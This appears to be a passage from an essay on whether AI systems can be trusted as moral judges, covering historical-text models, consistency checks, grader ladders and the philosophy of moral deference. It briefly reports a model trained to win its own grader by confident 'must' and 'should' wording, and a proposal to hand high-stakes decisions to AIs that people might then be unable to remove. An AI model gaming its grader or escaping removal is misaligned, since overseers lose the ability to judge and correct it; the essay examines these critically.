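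Yang built these models on Llama 3, which had already learned from recent text. Later researchers trained models from scratch on old text alone. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on text from before 1931. They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable the wording was to the model. This improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Asked whether there would be a second world war, talkie replied that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it also warned of smouldering hostilities in Europe (The Decoder, *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*).

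To test talkie on ethics, researchers could list practices that were common in 1930, such as beating schoolchildren, and have it estimate the probability that most people in 2026 would condemn each one. They could score the answers like any other forecasts and compare them with a forecast of no change. The list would have to include practices that people still accept, or a model could do well by predicting that everything would be condemned. Even a long list might contain few independent questions, because a model could correctly predict dozens of changes from the single trend that each generation had given rights to more people.

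A practical difficulty is that later material can get into a model's training texts. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model talkie can name the American president of 1936, six years after its texts are supposed to end. This can happen when old books are reprinted with new prefaces or when libraries misdate books. Later moral opinions could get in the same way, and they would be harder to spot than a president's name.

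Training a model to hold conversations can also give it modern views. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a current model, judged talkie's answers during this training. If talkie condemned the beating of schoolchildren, researchers would have to ask whether it had gone beyond the views of its time or had learned what a model from 2026 rewards. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with their own model, TypewriterLM. They took the answers in its conversational training from documents written before 1914 and allowed almost no words that weren't in the source passage. But Claude wrote the questions for one set of 1,000 examples, and people then checked them for later knowledge.

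These models also reason poorly by current standards. On a set of easy science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43% and talkie 56%, while a small modern model scored 77%. If TypewriterLM or talkie failed to anticipate a moral change, it might be because the model lacked ability, not because what people had written by then lacked the evidence.

By default, language models may mostly repeat the views in their training texts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave two models a period phrase about "the Jewish question", one produced an antisemitic stereotype of the time and the other an official-sounding report with invented population numbers. The phrase invited such output, whereas a neutral newspaper opening led to an ordinary birth notice. Still, a model that learns to continue old texts is likely to repeat their prejudices.

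Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had people predict whether talkie would call morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Afterwards, these participants were less inclined than those who did the same exercise with a current model to think that people used to be more moral. Perhaps talkie's verdicts struck them as old-fashioned or harsh. Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed. *Chronologic* (2026) adds that the written record is a biased sample of the past, and that a model of texts may not capture how their writers thought.

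The gaps in that record could matter a lot for moral questions. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, but nobody published it in full until 1978. A model trained on the published books of his time would be missing one of the best arguments for a change that came much later. Abolitionists, by contrast, published widely. A model trained on text from before 1800 would only have to recognise that the case against slavery was better than the case for it, without having to invent that case. That would be a more realistic test and closer to what the hospital committee needs.

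### Predicting moral change is not detecting moral truth

In 1907 Indiana passed a law that allowed the state to sterilise people against their will, and by the late 1930s about thirty American states had passed similar laws. A model trained on text from before 1907 might have predicted these laws from the growing enthusiasm for eugenics. Its forecast would have looked very accurate for the next three decades, but that accuracy would not have been evidence that the laws were right.

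Moral opinions change for many reasons, only some of which have to do with truth. Wars and labour shortages changed what people thought about women working, and cheap contraception changed what they thought about sex. A model could forecast such changes from economics and technology without judging whether the new opinions were better than the old ones. A good moral judge could also be a bad forecaster. Someone in 1750 who saw that slavery was wrong might have expected it to end within ten years, while a slave trader might have correctly predicted that it would last much longer.

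Researchers should therefore ask a historical model both what people will come to think and what is right. Later events can settle the forecast, but they bear on the moral answer only if we assume that opinion tends to improve. That assumption is more plausible for some changes than for others. The direction of a change is some evidence of what is right if people learned new facts or began to hear from those whom a practice had harmed, but much weaker evidence if opinion changed because one side won a war.

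Using today's opinions as the answer key also limits what the test can show. If people in 2026 have moral blind spots, as Yang thinks, a historical model would lose marks for each one it avoided.

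## Can a moral judge be tested by its consistency and its reasons?

Some mistakes can be found without knowing the right answer. Suppose the hospital's system gives a patient a 60% chance of being alive in a week and a 70% chance of being alive in a month. Anyone alive after a month was also alive after a week, so at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, whatever happens to the patient.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this observation into a method for testing systems that may be better at a task than their testers.

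### Finding errors without knowing the answers

To use the method, someone chooses a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers, such that

P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(y₁, y₂, …),

where the x's are the questions and the y's are their true answers. In the example, P is that both questions are about the same patient and the second covers a longer period. Q is that the second probability is no higher than the first. If the questions satisfy P and the system's answers don't satisfy Q, the system has made at least one error, though the check doesn't show which answer is wrong.

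Fluri and colleagues first tried consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Several exact checks follow from the rules of chess. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. If a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after that move.

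For most of the checks, the researchers took 400,000 positions from a database of real games. The rotations and reflections needed positions without pawns, which are rare in real games, so the researchers generated 200,000 artificial ones. In 20.2% of these, turning the board shifted Leela's evaluation by more than 0.05. In 0.09%, or about 180 positions, it shifted by more than 0.5, which is the difference between an even position and an expected score of 0.75. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move was played, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

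When the researchers gave Leela eight times as much search, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program designed to look for failures found up to nine times as many of the largest ones as random sampling did.

Leela's record of wins would not have revealed these mistakes. Fluri and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on a system with such failures to be correct when the stakes are high. Their warning is fair for single answers, but it gives the grandmaster little reason to prefer her own judgment, because Leela still plays far better than she does and she would presumably fail the same checks more often.

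The researchers also tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an early chatbot model, on bail decisions. They took the records of 1,560 suspects and wrote versions that changed only the suspect's criminal record, making it better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the original suspect but would have granted it if he had committed more or worse crimes.

This check assumes that a worse criminal record can't make someone a better candidate for bail. That assumption isn't a matter of logic, but nearly everyone accepts it, so the model's answers look absurd.

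### Which differences between cases are irrelevant?

An adviser should give the same advice on the same issue, and *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* calls this an "uncontroversial ethical requirement". People who accept the requirement can still disagree about which issues are the same. The rules of chess settle whether two positions are equivalent, but deciding whether two ethical cases are equivalent often takes moral judgment.

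Suppose the hospital's system approves of refusing a bed to a patient who will probably die anyway, but condemns moving such a patient out of a bed to make room for someone else. A committee member who judges actions only by their results would call these verdicts inconsistent, because in both cases the patient ends up without a bed. Another member thinks it is worse to take care away than never to start it. She would say that a system that gave both cases the same verdict had missed an important difference.

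How consistent a model looks depends on how it is tested. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who is in the wrong. Small changes to the wording reversed 7.5% of the models' verdicts. Most of that was noise, since 4–13% of verdicts changed when the models were given exactly the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, without changing what happened, reversed 24.3% of verdicts.

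No moral theory makes a verdict depend on a typing error, so the reversals in the first group that weren't noise were plainly mistakes. The second group is harder to judge because people who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out whatever makes them look bad, and a careful reader trusts their accounts less than a neutral observer's. Some of those reversals could therefore reflect sensible suspicion. To look into this, researchers could check whether the models were harder on people who told their own stories.

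Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, studied two other differences that might affect a verdict: whether an option involves acting, and whether the answer is "yes" or "no". Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that they gave 13 moral dilemmas to four language models and 285 Americans. The models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than the people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The models also leaned towards "no", even when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" meant the opposite. People didn't lean either way. The results were similar in a second experiment with new wordings, and in a third with everyday dilemmas from the same kind of forum that Sachdeva used.

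The tendency to answer "no" is more clearly a fault than the preference for doing nothing. If a system answers "no" when the committee asks whether to keep its rule, and "no" again when the committee asks whether to drop it, the system has contradicted itself. A preference for doing nothing could be a moral view, since many people think that harming someone is worse than letting them come to harm.

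Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this preference in *OMIT the Action* with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and it lies in pain on the road. You are with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version he will do it only if you tell him to, and in the second he will do it unless you stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will tell him to go ahead in the first version and let him proceed in the second, while someone who thinks it should live will say nothing in the first and stop him in the second. Lee and colleagues count a model as biased towards omission if it chooses to do nothing both times, so that the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

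Across eight models, most of them small or fairly old, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6.3% to 55%. The model with the lowest rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose to intervene both times in 22.7% of pairs, so it was often inconsistent in the other direction. In each of three model families, the larger model had less omission bias. The researchers kept scenarios on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on these and 12% on the scenarios they left out, so the bias is probably less common on easier questions.

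But a person could do nothing both times on principle. She might think that she must not order a killing and has no duty to prevent her friend from carrying one out. A test that scores her as biased assumes that only the outcome matters. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, make the similar but more general point that anyone who corrects biases has to choose which to keep.

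Her defence is less convincing when the hospital committee is deciding. Suppose the managers will introduce a new rule unless the committee stops it, and the system advises against stopping it. If the managers had asked the committee whether to adopt the rule, the system would have advised against adopting it. The committee is responsible for the hospital's policy in both cases, so it is hard to see why the managers' choice of procedure should decide which patients get beds.

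The members could use only checks that they all accept. Even if they disagree about the present rule, they can agree that a verdict shouldn't depend on the order in which the question lists the patients, and that a rule doesn't become fairer if it cuts the kidney patients' chances further without helping anyone else. Failing one of these checks would count against the system no matter which members were right about the rule.

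### Why a consistent judge can be consistently wrong

A program that refused bail to everyone would always pass the bail check, since it would never grant bail to the suspect with the worse record. Simpler rules are easier to apply consistently. Fluri and colleagues think this is why GPT-3.5-turbo did better on bail, where it had only a few facts to consider, than on forecasts about the world.

A consistency check can put bounds on a system's error rate. Suppose a system answers pairs of yes-or-no questions whose true answers must match, and its own answers differ in a fraction d of the pairs. Each of those pairs contains exactly one wrong answer, and every other pair contains either none or two, so the error rate is at least d/2 and at most 1 − d/2. If a change of point of view makes no moral difference, the 24.3% reversal rate in Sachdeva's study means that the models gave the wrong verdict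 at least 12% of the time and at most 88% of the time. If they had never changed their verdicts, their error rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

Reversal rates can't rank judges either. A judge who is right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, will give different answers to 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of such pairs, while one who is always wrong will give matching answers to all of them.

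A system can also get better at one check without becoming more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 separately for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it wouldn't, the two answers were far from adding up to 100% in 10.9% of cases. Telling the model to write down the opposite question first and answer both together cut this to 2.9%. But large differences between its forecasts for reworded versions of the same question became more common, rising from 12.5% to 17.3% of cases. The researchers treat this as weak evidence because they tried only a few prompts, but it is still a reason to keep some checks secret from the people who train a system.

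The committee should insist on consistency anyway, because if rewording a question can reverse the verdict, whoever words the question decides the answer. A member who wanted to keep the present rule could keep rewording the question until the system agreed with him, then tell the others to defer to its verdict.

### Judging the reasons as well as the verdict

A judge's reasons may reveal that it is wrong even when its rulings are consistent. If the system always ruled against kidney patients and explained that dialysis is expensive, the committee would know that the system had answered a question about cost instead of the committee's question about fairness.

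Researchers have paid much more attention to models' verdicts than to their consistency or reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 75% compared answers with a reference standard, such as the majority view of online workers. 41% measured consistency, and 39% measured the quality of the reasoning. Three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

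None of the 69 tested whether the reasons a model gave had actually produced its verdict. The hospital could test this itself. If the system says the rule is unfair because it counts a long-standing illness against people, the committee can describe a rule that ignores long-standing illness but is otherwise the same. If the system still calls the new rule unfair but gives a different reason, its first reason probably didn't produce the verdict, or at least not on its own.

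Snoswell and colleagues think that most complex moral problems have no single answer on which reasonable people would agree. They would therefore judge an AI by whether it is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it justifies them adequately, it treats morally similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. These are good qualities in a colleague, but they don't give the committee grounds for deference. Two of its members could meet all four requirements and still disagree about the rule, and a system that met them would have earned a place in the discussion but no authority over the other members. Somebody also has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and a doctor in 1955 might have ruled out telling patients that they were dying.

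Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested reasoning in more detail by dividing it into five tasks: picking out the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall conclusion, and identifying what else one would need to know. In their first experiment, six language models and members of the public responded to 12 scenarios from published research. Another 590 people compared the responses in pairs and chose the better one for each task. No model did significantly worse than the public on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five.

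Those scenarios might have been in the models' training data. They also left out nearly everything irrelevant, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues started from unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words and left the relevant facts among irrelevant details. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at picking out the relevant features, and the other three did about as well. The models remained as good as the public at explaining why features mattered and at reaching a conclusion.

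The researchers used the same kind of statistical model that underlies Elo ratings, so the change can be expressed as a chance of winning. At picking out relevant features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses would beat the public's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second, a clear drop. The human responses were better than average, because the researchers had chosen the best one for each scenario. Companies have since replaced all six models, so the result is mainly a warning against relying on tidy test questions. The hospital's system would have to find what matters in a thick file of medical notes where nobody has marked it.

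The second experiment also included responses from professional philosophers, which the raters judged no better than the public's. Philosophers may have no special skill at these tasks, or untrained raters may be unable to recognise it. We can't tell which, because the raters' choices were the only measure of quality. The raters also didn't agree especially closely. On average, 73% of those who judged a pair chose the more popular response. If eight people chose at random, the more popular response would get about 64% of the votes on average.

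### When an audience prefers the machine's advice

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist advice column for the *New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

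Scientific American reported that an early version of the paper claimed language models had in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning. The published title refers only to *perceived* expertise, which is more accurate. GPT-4o was also one of the four models that Cheung and colleagues found to lean towards "no". A reader can't notice that fault in a single polished answer, because it shows only when somebody asks the question again in the opposite form.

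Ratings may even have helped cause the fault. In their fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues found both biases in Llama 3.1 after its chatbot training but not before. Dolan quotes Maier as concluding that developers need systematic tests for inconsistency as well as people's ratings of a model's answers.

Ratings also depend on how an answer is written and who readers think wrote it. In an experiment by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, described in The Psychologist, 286 participants read ten pairs of moral evaluations, with one in each pair by a person and the other by an AI. They tended to rate the AI's as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. Undergraduates had written the human answers, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference in ratings to style. *A moral Turing test* reports that people agreed more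 with a moral justification when they believed a human had written it, whether or not one had.

### Can weaker judges grade stronger ones?

A chess beginner can confirm a checkmate she could not have found. Snoswell and colleagues point out that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, and they hope developers can use good graders of moral reasoning to train better moral reasoners.

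The escalating ladder plan in Bentham's Bulldog's Forethought post relies on the same gap between recognising good work and producing it. Under the plan, philosophers grade AI systems, and the best of these systems grade their successors. Bentham's Bulldog observes that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. If every grader can recognise work a little better than its own, each generation can be a little better than the one before, and after enough generations the systems could be far better than any human philosopher.

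The post says graders should mark the reasoning and not the conclusion, except when the conclusion is so obviously wrong that the reasoning must have gone badly wrong somewhere. Its example is a system that concludes the earth is flat. This exception is sensible, but it is risky in ethics. If graders in 1785 had read Bentham's essay against punishing sex between men, most would have thought its conclusion as obviously wrong as a flat earth and marked the essay down.

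The plan also fails if the gap closes at some level, so that graders can no longer recognise work better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog would find this a bit surprising, because the gap exists in so many other fields. But people might not notice if it happened, because the graders would still give each generation higher marks than the last.

In chess, a weaker judge has been used to rank stronger players. In *Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions* (2006), Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used an engine called Crafty to compare world champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. They measured how much worse Crafty rated each champion's moves than its own choices, and José Raúl Capablanca had the smallest average difference. An obvious objection was that several of the champions were stronger than Crafty. In a follow-up with Aritz Pérez, *How Trustworthy Is Crafty's Analysis of World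 Chess Champions?* (2008), they concluded that a stronger program, a deeper search or a larger set of positions would probably not change the order of players whose scores were clearly different.

A weak grader can rank players correctly because many of its mistakes affect them all alike. If Crafty wrongly criticises one good move in ten, no matter who plays it, all the champions' scores get worse by about the same amount. Random mistakes only mean that Crafty needs to grade more moves, as with the unreliable referee who scores moral verdicts.

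However, the grader's errors must not favour one candidate over another. Capablanca liked simple positions, while Mikhail Tal was famous for sacrifices that could take many moves to justify. If Crafty couldn't see far enough ahead, it would have counted some of Tal's best moves as blunders, and analysing more of his games would only have reinforced the error. Guid and Bratko knew that style could distort the ranking, and they also compared the champions after adjusting for how complicated their positions were.

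The method was also limited because a player could get a perfect score only by choosing the same moves as Crafty. A copy of Crafty would therefore have scored higher than every champion, and higher than today's Stockfish, which would easily beat Crafty. The method could rank human champions, but it could not have identified a player who was much better than all of them for reasons that Crafty's analysis missed.

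A grader of moral reasoning can favour a candidate for its tone. Suppose system A reasons slightly better than system B and would win 55% of comparisons before an unbiased grader. The grader actually used also likes confident writing, and B writes confidently enough to win 62% of comparisons when the arguments are equally good. Under the model behind Elo ratings, A would then win only about 43% of the time. After ten thousand comparisons, the committee would be almost certain that B was the better reasoner.

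Something like this may have happened in an experiment reported in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026). A small language model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote arguments about 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, eight at a time for each dilemma. The same model compared the arguments in pairs, and its training rewarded whatever made an argument win. The model was a reasonable grader at first. It was tested on a separate set of arguments that people had rated. When people strongly preferred one argument in a pair and the model chose the same argument whichever one came first, it agreed with people 93% of the time. When people were almost evenly divided, it did little better than chance.

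The training made the model more decisive. Reversing the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. A committee that checked only for this kind of consistency would have considered the training a success. But given each side's account of the same quarrel in turn, the model still agreed with both narrators 44.0% of the time, down from 45.3%. It also accepted questionable assumptions in users' posts slightly more often, and its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

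The model's arguments had changed mainly in style. They used "must" and "should" much more often, and the grader had rewarded such words more than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to reach firm conclusions may also learn to accept whatever premises the user supplies, since that is the quickest way to reach one. They didn't test this explanation.

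The model didn't become a better grader, either. When it reached the same decision in both orders, it agreed with people about as often as before, but it failed to reach a clear decision on 47.3% of pairs, up from 33.5%. This is a bad sign for the ladder, which needs each generation to grade better as well as argue better. Still, the experiment used a single small model that graded its own work, and the researchers trained it only once in each of three versions. Larger models might do better if philosophers picked them as graders and they graded other systems' work.

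Before relying on such graders, people could test them with planted mistakes. They could take a sound argument about the bed rule, add a false premise or remove a step, and rewrite the result in a more confident tone. A grader that preferred the damaged version would be rewarding tone. But people can plant only mistakes they can recognise, and later generations of the ladder would need graders that catch mistakes no human philosopher would notice.

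## Would moral deference still differ if the machine's reliability were known?

Suppose researchers have overcome all these problems of evidence, and everyone knows that the hospital's system answers 90% of hard moral questions correctly and the committee 70%. The system's verdict is that the bed rule is unfair. The committee members are as well informed and impartial as the system, but they still can't see what is wrong with the rule. They have the same kind of reason to give up the rule as the grandmaster had to drop her opening. Many people would still feel uneasy if the committee did so, and philosophers disagree about why.

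### A puzzle about geography

McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, turns this unease into a challenge for moral realists. Cory Davia and Michele Palmira illustrate it in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*. Luc asks Sarah, who knows geography, where Tartu is, and believes her when she says it is in Estonia. John asks Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, whether it is permissible to eat meat, and believes her when she says it is. John's belief seems suspicious in a way that Luc's does not. But if there are deep moral facts, some people should be better than others at discovering them. Deferring to them should then seem, in McGrath's words, "no more peculiar than deference about scientific matters or geography".

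Relativists and emotivists can easily explain the difference, since they don't believe in such facts. Davia and Palmira point out that the puzzle arises for any view, realist or not, on which the answer to a moral question doesn't depend on who is asking. Korsgaard's Kantian constructivism is one such view.

The unease extends to uncontroversial subjects. Nearly everyone agrees that torturing babies is wrong, but a man who believed it only because a friend had told him would seem at least as odd as John.

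### Deferring to an equal

Davia and Palmira think John's mistake is to defer to an equal. McGrath limits her puzzle to pure moral deference, which rules out advisers who are better informed or more clear-headed. But two people equal in those ways are very close to epistemic peers, who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Adopting a peer's view wholesale would be a mistake on any subject. Some philosophers think you should keep your own view when a peer disagrees, and others think you should meet halfway or suspend judgment. If one member is 80% confident that the rule is fair and an equally good judge is 20% confident, she might move to 50%, but no view in this debate implies she should move to 20%.

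If this is the whole explanation, the unease should disappear once everyone knows the machine is better. A system that is right 90% of the time is not the peer of a committee that is right 70% of the time. Davia and Palmira allow that moral experts may exist outside the puzzle's restricted cases and that deferring to them might not be suspicious, though they don't discuss machines.

The system is not the committee's equal, though, because its advantage must come either from reasoning better from the same facts or from detecting moral facts that the members miss. In the first case, the committee's deference is impure, much like asking a sober friend for advice when drunk. In the second, the deference is on a purely moral matter, and the system has evidence that the members lack.

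### What the user of Google Morals lacks

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. He argues that even if we knew the app was reliable, there would still be something less than ideal about a person who simply deferred to it.

He also describes a man who has lost his memory. If the man learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should believe it again. But it seems odd for him to believe that abortion is wrong just because he learns that he used to believe it, even though he has no reason to suspect his former self of trying to manipulate him. Davia and Palmira could reply that his former self knew more than he does about his wife but was only his equal on abortion.

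The philosopher Alison Hills thinks that people who defer on moral questions lack understanding. As Howell reports her account, someone who understands why a rule is unfair can follow an explanation of why and give one in her own words. She can also reason from the explanation to the verdict and back, including in similar cases. A committee that has only the system's verdict on intensive-care beds can't tell whether the same objection applies to its kidney transplant waiting list.

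Moral understanding is most useful to people whose adviser may be unavailable next time, so a reliable system that is always available makes it less necessary. But Hills and McGrath also think understanding matters to the moral quality of an action. McGrath describes an ideal of "doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right", which someone who knows only the verdict can't fully achieve.

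Howell replies that a person can defer and still act for the right reason. In his example, Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, whereas Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. This reply is a little too simple. A lie is presumably wrong because of something about the person it deceives, and Sally may have no idea what that is.

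Davia and Palmira argue that a lack of understanding can't explain all the unease about moral deference. Suppose a neurosurgeon is going to erase your memory of a moral decision as soon as you make it. You will gain no lasting understanding whether you think it through yourself or defer to a moral philosopher whose judgment is as good as yours, but they still find deferring suspicious. However, it is much less clear that anything would be wrong with deferring to an adviser you knew was far better than you, rather than an equal as in their example.

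Howell offers two different counterexamples, Urkel and Ursula. Urkel knows every detail of moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks the app whether it is bad to cause unnecessary pain. With the app's answers as starting points, he can explain and defend all his conclusions. Ursula explains herself poorly, but she reliably does the right thing and feels the right way about it. Howell sees something admirable in her that Urkel may lack, even though Urkel has Hills's kind of understanding and Ursula mostly doesn't.

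Howell thinks deferrers lack a connection between their beliefs and their character. A generous person is disposed to give, feels good about giving and believes she should do it. Howell's "Gary the Googler" distrusts his own moral judgment and looks up every answer in an app. His one real virtue is that he cares about getting moral questions right and is good at it. But if the app tells him to give money away, his belief that he should doesn't come from generosity, and he may resent giving it.

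This account of what is missing is plausible, but it gives Gary little reason to delete the app. He would be no more generous without it, and he would make more mistakes. Howell accepts that people should often defer, perhaps almost always when they can't otherwise learn what is right without substantial effort or sacrifice. Knutzen (2021) similarly defends a moderate pessimism about moral deference, the view that there are reasons against deferring, but that other reasons can outweigh them.

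### Other people pay for the mistakes

If the committee makes 100 hard decisions using its own judgment, it will get about 30 wrong. If it follows the system, it will get about 10 wrong. Patients would suffer from the 20 extra mistakes. A member who insisted on deciding for herself, so that her decisions would express her own understanding and character, would be putting her moral standing ahead of the patients' treatment.

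Enoch (2014) argues in *A Defense Of Moral Deference* that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal. On this view, deferring to a moral expert is sometimes required, and can even be admirable.

Enoch still thinks something is fishy about moral deference, and he traces this to the emotions that go with moral judgment. Indignation and guilt are usually about something in particular, such as what a rule does to a patient. Someone who knows only that the rule is wrong in some way has little to feel indignant about. Enoch adds that people are uneasy about opaque moral evidence of any kind. Trusting a lamp that reliably lit up near unjust rules would feel odd too, although nobody would be deferring to another person's judgment.

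The strongest reply to Enoch is that the committee may owe patients understanding as well as good decisions. If a man asks why his mother didn't get a bed, "a system that is usually right told us to use this rule" is a poor answer. He can't challenge it or tell whether the committee overlooked something about her. So the members have a reason to seek understanding apart from concern for their own moral standing. But he would surely rather have a fair rule that nobody can yet explain than an unfair one with a good explanation. The committee can adopt the system's verdict and keep working on the explanation.

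*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions themselves. Its conditions include strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, their willingness to revise their values, and their success on lower-stakes decisions such as running a company. The post compares this to representative democracy, where voters hand power to other people. But voters can remove a representative at the next election, while people might be unable to remove the AIs after a complete handoff. The committee doesn't face this problem as long as it can resume making its own decisions.

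### Cheating and studying

Chess players may study with an engine the night before a tournament game, but consulting one during the game is cheating. The tournament is supposed to show which player is better, and an engine's moves are no evidence of that. Whether using an engine is cheating also depends on the rules the players have accepted. In correspondence chess, where a game can last for months, the main international federation allows both players to use engines.

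A committee that refuses the system's help puts patients at risk, and they didn't agree to take part in a test of the members' characters. A player who refuses an engine's help risks losing her own game. This difference counts against comparing moral decisions to tournament games, as someone might who thinks moral decisions matter mainly for what they show about a person's character. On that view, a committee that follows the system has earned no credit for its decision.

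Howell describes a surgeon who relies on a medical textbook, and wouldn't think much of him as a surgeon even if he used it flawlessly. But a patient who had to choose between him and a colleague who worked from memory and made more mistakes should choose the surgeon with the book.

Some moral acts are closer to a tournament game because the other person wants your own judgment. An apology is worth less if the offender doesn't know what he did wrong and is sorry only because an app told him to be. A friend who asks whether she treated her sister badly may want to know what *you* think.

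Studying is the better comparison for the committee, because its members can learn from the system between shortages. Go professionals' own play improved after they could explore an engine's lines themselves. However, a player eventually has to play without her engine, while the committee doesn't have to switch its system off when a shortage begins.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare moral advisers to satellite navigation, which can weaken people's ability to find their way. People with permanent access to a machine that gives verdicts without reasons may be no better at moral judgment when it breaks down than before they had it, and may be worse. This matters even if everyone knows the system is reliable today, because the hospital needs people who can notice if an update makes the system less reliable.

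Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also report an argument from the philosopher Iskra Fileva that people have a duty to their community to use their own moral judgment. Those who defer leave that work to others and may adopt an authority's mistakes. This is a good reason for a society not to let everyone defer to one fallible adviser. The reason is weaker when the adviser is known to be much more reliable than the community, though somebody still has to keep checking that this is true.

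### How people take a machine's moral advice

In practice, people may treat reliable and unreliable advisers alike. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three experiments in Britain to test whether AI advice changes people's moral judgments, and whether people defer to it or find its reasons convincing. In one of the everyday dilemmas they used, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

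In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed source made no significant difference, although participants rated the human as more reliable.

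In the second experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. For half of them, the researchers had told the chatbot to give useless advice during the trial. When asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, for example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of this version at −33 and the good version at 38. Both groups then read the same advice on the dilemma, and it was no less persuasive when it came from the bad version. It moved people slightly more, though that difference could easily be chance.

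This result could mean that participants ignored the adviser and judged its reasons for themselves. The third experiment, with 663 people, tested that explanation. Everyone tried the good version of AdviceAI and then read a recommendation to choose the selfish option. The recommendation came with sensible reasons, absurd reasons (such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated), or only a neutral summary of the dilemma. Sensible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than the neutral summary. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way, towards the altruistic option.

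Landes and colleagues conclude that people take moral advice one piece at a time and defer to it if it "seems good enough", unless something is obviously wrong with it. That fits the results, but the experiment can't rule out that reasons have a small effect. Going by the paper's averages, answers became about 10 points more selfish with sensible reasons and 7 points without them, and the experiment was too small to detect a 3-point difference reliably. It also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the change could have come from people thinking about the dilemma again. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* did find that giving reasons makes advice more influential.

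The second experiment is the most worrying for the hospital. Under Lange's rule, an adviser that had just recommended potted plants no longer deserved deference. If the committee members behaved like the participants, they would give the system's next verdict as much weight after a run of terrible advice as after a run of excellent advice. Proof that the system was reliable would give them a good reason to defer, but they might have deferred just as much without it.

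### Advisers that ask questions

Another response is to design advisers that don't invite deference. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish "authority machines", which tell people what to do, from "inspiration machines", which help people work it out. Similarly, a friend can tell you that it is raining, or she can point at the window so that you see for yourself and don't have to trust her.

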